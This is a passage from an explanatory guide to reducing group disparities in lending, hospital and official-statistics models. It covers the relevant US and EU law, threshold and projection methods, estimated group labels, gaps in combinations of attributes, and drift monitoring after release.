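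The opposing argument is that considering groups when designing a policy differs from treating individuals differently. Commenters who opposed the rule made a similar argument, that disparate-impact liability doesn't require lenders to prefer anyone or reach particular outcomes. In a related employment case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a city could not discard promotion exam results because of the candidates' race without strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court accepted that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test that is fair to people of every race. Training a fairer model resembles designing a test, while adjusting scores by group resembles changing the results, though courts might not apply this analogy to credit.

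Separate group thresholds can be defended when equal scores imply different risks in two groups, because a single threshold then holds the groups to different standards of risk. However, separate thresholds may not help the disadvantaged group. In the lending example, 85% of high scorers in A repay but only 68% in B, so applying the same standard of risk would be stricter for B. Regardless, Regulation B makes no exception for such thresholds when they are based on race or sex, so a US lender should treat them as unavailable and take legal advice before using race or sex in training.

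For-profit lenders have also lost most of an alternative, special purpose credit programmes, which let them offer credit to a group that would otherwise not get it. Under the new rule, they can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible.

### A lender that owns its whole pipeline

Suppose the lender offers personal loans and chooses equal opportunity because it wants to stop refusing creditworthy people in B. It controls the data, the training code and the thresholds, so only the law and the lender's own records restrict which intervention it can use.

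In the United States, the lender would start with changes that don't depend on anyone's group, such as correcting wrongly recorded defaults and finding features that better predict repayment for applicants whom the current score serves badly. These features matter a great deal, because if the model's only input is a high or low score and it doesn't receive the group label, neither reweighing nor a training constraint can do anything useful. If lawyers approve the use of group labels in training, the lender can compare the two methods using the same type of model and the same permitted difference between groups.

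In a country where the lender may use group membership in decisions, it would instead train the most accurate model it can and use validation data to choose a threshold for each group. It should fix the number of loans in advance to limit levelling down.

A real lender also doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could estimate how many would by approving a few of them at random. If it did this for 50 of the example's 594 low scorers, about 13 would repay and 37 would default. The defaults would be expensive, but without such loans the lender cannot measure its true positive rates properly.

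### A hospital with a vendor's closed model

A European hospital buys a model that predicts which patients will become seriously ill, and offers early appointments to those with high scores. The harm is a missed illness, so equal opportunity is again the natural criterion. The hospital sees only the scores, so it can only use post-processing.

The hospital should first find out what the model predicts. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a widely used US tool predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Equal true positive rates for predicting cost would not have corrected this, so the hospital needs to compare the scores with its own records of illness.

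Suppose the hospital finds that the threshold catches 80% of the patients in A who become ill and 60% of those in B. It could lower the threshold for B, if the law allows, or for everyone. If lowering it for everyone raises the rates to 90% and 80%, the difference halves, nobody loses an appointment and the hospital doesn't need to know a new patient's group. But this requires more appointments, including some for people who would have stayed well. When appointments are limited, the hospital has to compare this option with a separate threshold for B.

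Article 4a allows the hospital, as a deployer, to use ethnicity data for the audit under the six conditions. It can't send those data to the vendor, so it must run the audit itself and share only totals that identify nobody. The European Union also requires suppliers to agree technical access in writing with the provider of a high-risk system, but this protects only the company that builds the system. The hospital should therefore negotiate its own contract that guarantees access to numerical scores rather than yes-or-no answers, and advance notice of every model update.

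A fair projection would be a poor choice here, because the vendor's model takes the original columns as input and nobody at the hospital can retrain it on projected ones.

### A statistics office with unknown users

A statistics office wants to publish records that others will use to train models. It doesn't know which outcomes they will predict or what thresholds they will set. That rules out in-processing and post-processing, as well as reweighing and relabelling, which are specific to one outcome. Waller and colleagues note that changing a dataset is considered intrusive. This objection is especially serious for official statistics, because researchers who study discrimination need the group labels and the original values.

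The office can resolve this by keeping the unaltered records under controlled access for approved researchers and publishing a separate file of projected features for people who want to train predictive models. Distribution-equalizing fair PCA suits the public file because the file's users need no group labels. The office should publish the results of its leakage tests with the file and warn users that adding a postcode could restore the group information the projection removed.

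Hiding the group does not make the records anonymous. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, review techniques for data minimization, the GDPR principle that personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. They call the number of features someone can access a naive measure of privacy, because features may be correlated. Better tests check whether someone can reconstruct the original values, link the records to other data or single out an individual. The office needs these tests as well as a leakage test. Its legal position is also harder than the hospital's, because data minimization depends on a purpose, and the office's future users haven't stated theirs. An office that only publishes data is probably neither a provider nor a deployer of an AI system, so it would need a legal basis other than Article 4a.

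A fair projection also makes sense elsewhere when many later models will use the same numerical features, new people's groups are unknown or can't be used, and the groups differ mainly in their averages. It is usually the wrong choice for one known task when the organisation is allowed to use the group in decisions, because thresholds then preserve more useful information. It also fails when the direction that reveals the group is the one that predicts the outcome. If the office only wants to publish a map or summary that describes every group well, error-equalizing fair PCA is the better choice.

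### When group labels are missing

Many organisations never recorded people's demographic groups. Regulation B restricts what US lenders may collect, and allows them to use some information only for a self-test of their compliance. Organisations without group data often estimate each person's group, for example from surname and address.

Wrong estimates distort the measured gap. Suppose that 90% of the applicants whom the lender labels A really belong to A, and 80% of those it labels B belong to B. If the errors are unrelated to acceptance within each group, the measured gap is

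$$(0.9 + 0.8 - 1) \times 31 \approx 22 \text{ points}$$

instead of 31. The lender could divide by 0.7 to correct it, but the assumption often fails. Members of B who live in areas where most people belong to A may be richer than the rest of B, so the lender both mislabels them and accepts them more often. This widens the measured gap and can even make it larger than the real one.

Asking a random sample of applicants which group they belong to is better where the law permits it, because their answers show how often the estimated groups are wrong and for whom. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep using estimated groups to check their compliance. The CFPB declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

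### Combinations of attributes

A model can satisfy a criterion for each attribute separately and still treat a combination badly. Suppose half of each group in the lending example are women, and a new model has these acceptance rates:

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Group B | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| All | 40% | 40% | 40% |

There is no gap between A and B or between women and men, but men in B are more than twice as likely as women in B to get a loan.

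The direct remedy is to treat each combination of attributes as a group when setting weights, constraints or thresholds. This requires more data, and the method must satisfy more conditions. With four ethnic groups and two sexes, fair PCA removes four directions to equalize the group averages for each attribute separately, but seven to equalize them across all eight combinations.

Small groups can also show gaps that are due only to chance. Splitting those eight combinations into three age bands gives 24, with an average of 42 people each among 1,000 applicants. Even if applicants in every combination had the same 40% chance of acceptance, the highest and lowest observed rates would typically differ by about 29 percentage points. An auditor should therefore compare the observed gap with the gap expected from chance alone, and pool several years of records for small combinations instead of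 excluding those groups.

### Signs of failure

| Failure | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The correction works only on training data | The gap is near zero in training and wide on new records | Choose thresholds and penalties on held-out records |
| The model has stopped predicting | Accuracy is no better than a constant answer, or nearly everyone gets the same decision | Allow a larger gap or change the method |
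| The correction misses combinations | Each attribute passes but some combinations differ by more than chance would explain | Treat the combinations as groups |
| The correction wears off | The gap grows after retraining or a change in applicants | Repeat the procedure from step 6 |

All these checks can also miss a failure if the test data have the same flaws as the training data. Narla cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled hiring data appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers measured it with data from an audit study. In audit studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group.

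### Monitoring after release

Retraining changes the scores, so thresholds chosen for the old model may no longer fit. The applicants can change too, even if the model stays the same. Narla proposes a monitor that adds up small excesses over time instead of judging each period alone. With a limit of 10 points and a tolerance of 1 point, the running total is

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + \mathrm{gap}_t - 0.11\big)$$

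and the monitor raises an alert when $S_t$ exceeds 0.1. A steady gap of 20 points triggers it in the second month, whereas a gap of 12 points takes 11 months.

Narla tested the monitor on 21 models adjusted with group thresholds, simulating a drift in which each gap moved 60% of the way back to its original size. Nine models triggered an alert within two observations of release, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 10 points. Five models had met the limit and triggered an alert seven or eight observations into the drift. The other seven never triggered one, although one model's gap reached about 13 points. Because the drift was simulated, these results don't measure how often real models drift.

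A small lender would need different settings. With 60 applicants from A and 40 from B each month, and a true acceptance rate of 40% in both groups, chance alone produces a gap of more than 21 points in about one month in 28. Each such month triggers an alert by itself, so the chance of a false alarm within a year is at least one in three. The lender should pool several months or raise the alert level.

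A lender can measure acceptance gaps immediately, but it can measure true positive rates only after borrowers repay or default. Monitoring also requires group labels, which is difficult under the EU's deletion rule. A lender could collect a new sample for each audit and delete it afterwards, if it can show each time that the data are strictly necessary. In the United States, Regulation B already requires lenders whose statistical scores use age to check regularly that the scores still predict repayment. A lender can measure its acceptance gap during the same review if it may lawfully hold the group labels.
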